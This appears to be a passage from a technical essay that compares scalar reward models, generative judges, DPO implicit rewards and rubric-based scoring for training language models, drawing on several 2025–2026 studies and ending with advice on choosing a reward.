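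Judges may gain more from larger backbones than scalar models do. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang and colleagues compared public scalar models with judges on seven tests. Three scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged 65.7 to 68.7, and one with 70 billion averaged 71.8. Their own judge averaged 73.0 with 32 billion parameters but only 63.4 with 7 billion. (The paper reports 64.8 for the smaller judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4.) Wang and colleagues conclude that scalar models benefit little from size.

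That conclusion is too strong for this evidence, because the scalar models came from different developers and used different data. Before they were trained as judges, the underlying language models improved even more with size, from 52.1 to 66.7. Scalar models did improve steadily with size in the controlled experiments by Stiennon and colleagues.

Better comparisons can also raise a scalar model's accuracy considerably. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of responses for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons. People judging science questions needed relevant degrees, and those judging code needed professional experience. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. Reward models built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and trained on this data reached 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench,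 where the previous best was 70.1. Judge models trained on the same data were more accurate still, so good data narrows the gap between scalar models and judge models but doesn't necessarily close it.

A judge that writes a critique should also be easier to inspect than one that only gives a score. But the critique may not give the real reason for the score, since even strong judges often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique.

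### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

DPO's implicit reward is often less accurate than a scalar head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and the same loss. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
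|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths responses | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths responses from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did much worse when the task stayed the same but the wording changed. Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step affects the score of a new response, assuming for simplicity that the backbone is frozen. For a scalar head, the change is proportional to

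h_new · (h_preferred − h_rejected),

where each h is the hidden state at the end of a response and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains too, even if it shares no words with the original.

Training changes an implicit reward through the output layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token. If each response is a single token and labelers prefer "yes" to "no", training changes only the rows for "yes" and "no". The relative probability of "sure" and "never" stays the same, so training doesn't improve how the implicit reward ranks them. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simple setting its accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50 per cent, while a scalar head can rank them correctly if the hidden states are well organised.

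In longer responses, the implicit reward can rank paraphrases backwards. Making one word more likely in a given context takes probability away from other words that would fit there, including its synonyms. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The scalar heads always ranked the paraphrases correctly, while the implicit rewards did so about 2 per cent of the time.

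A model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which the solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward recognised correct routes 99 per cent of the time, although the model could not produce any. This is evidence against other researchers' suggestion that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same model must also learn to write good responses.

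Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain every result in the table. After training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate than the scalar head on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

### Training a policy against each reward

Benchmark accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well a reward trains a policy, and this is as true of judges as of scalar heads. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar model and a judge on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations. They then trained a policy of the same size against each, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. GRPO needs no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one, and divides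 by the standard deviation. These are the results for a policy that reasons before it answers:

| Training signal | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 7.0 | 48.8 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| Scalar head | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge, probability of verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
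| Judge, number of wins | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

When the reward was the probability of the verdict, the judge beat the scalar head on two tests and lost on three. After writing a critique that favours response A, a judge gives "A" a probability close to 1, whether A is slightly better or far better. The reward is then almost all or nothing, while a scalar head gives graded scores. To get a graded reward from the judge, Wang and colleagues had it compare the policy's responses with each other and counted each response's wins. With this reward, the judge beat the scalar head on all five tests.

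That is the best evidence here for using a judge in reinforcement learning, and the gain on mathematics suggests that the improvement is more than higher grades from the language models that score the chat tests. But the main comparison doesn't include a scalar head whose scores are converted into wins in the same way, so some of the improvement may come from using ranks as the reward, which a scalar head could provide with far less compute.

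Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that reasoning before the verdict can make a judge less useful for training a policy. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of stories, then used them to train creative-writing policies. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others output only "A" or "B", which takes about as little computation as a scalar head. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings from a 32-billion-parameter reference judge.

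With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end, a pattern typical of over-optimisation. The reference judge was also an answer-only model, so it may have shared errors with the judges whose policies scored higher, and a smaller test with a different reference judge was inconclusive overall. The two groups of judges also learned by different methods, and none had a scalar head. The study is therefore a reason not to choose a judge by accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that reasoning is harmful.

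### What rubrics and checks add

A rubric can improve a judge, but only if its principles are good. In the DeepSeek experiments, Gemma 2 judged 59.1 per cent of RewardBench's difficult chat questions correctly without any principles, 64.0 per cent with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0 per cent with principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. The last figure is optimistic because selecting those principles required knowing the right answers. GPT-4o gained nothing from writing its own principles.

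Rubric-like scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *CE-RM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter judge that scores single responses against a unified set of criteria. These scores were the reward for training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 50,000 prompts. When the judge used extra computation for scoring, the trained model beat the larger Qwen3-14B on Arena-Hard.

Automatic checks are the most reliable rewards where they exist, but they cover only what a rule can test. A program that passes its tests may still be hard to read, which is why the instructions for HelpSteer3 asked annotators to consider comments and coding style. A story has no correct answer to check. Checks that return only 1 or 0 also give GRPO nothing to learn from when all the responses in a group pass or all fail. A scalar head can still rank those responses, although GRPO then magnifies small differences in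 score, including those that are only noise.

### Where developers still use scalar heads

Scalar reward models remain common for tasks that programs can't check. *RRC*, published in August 2026, argues for judges but reports that developers typically train scalar models in practice. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, developers who use rule-based rewards for mathematics, logic and competitive programming still stress the need for human feedback elsewhere. NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter scalar model from December 2025, built for its Nemotron-Cascade models, is one example of a scalar model in use.

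Developers use reward models to filter training data as well as for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues cite the reports on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 as examples. A scalar head suits filtering because the task involves scoring a very large number of texts once each. Scalar models also help to train judges. Wang and colleagues used one to predict how closely a judge's critique would match a human critique, so that people didn't have to write critiques for the whole dataset.

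This evidence comes mainly from open models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data in 2025, but that doesn't show what kind of reward model they trained.

### Choosing a reward

If a program can check a task's output against answers or tests, that check should be the first choice. If style or clarity also matters, a scalar head can score it separately.

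For open-ended tasks, a scalar head is the sensible default when a developer has tens of thousands of careful comparisons and must score hundreds of thousands of responses. It also suits best-of-N sampling and data filtering, which require scoring many responses. The case for a scalar head is strongest when the comparisons include responses from the policy.

A generative judge is worth using when comparisons are scarce and an existing language model judges the task well, or when few judgments are needed, as in choosing between finished models. In reinforcement learning, counting a response's wins works better than using the probability the judge assigns to its verdict. A rubric makes sense when the developer can state the requirements in advance and needs to see which ones a response failed, as with a company's rules on medical advice.

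DPO is a reasonable choice for a team that has comparisons but lacks the resources for reinforcement learning. For scoring new text, its implicit reward is a poor substitute for a scalar head unless tests on that kind of text show otherwise.
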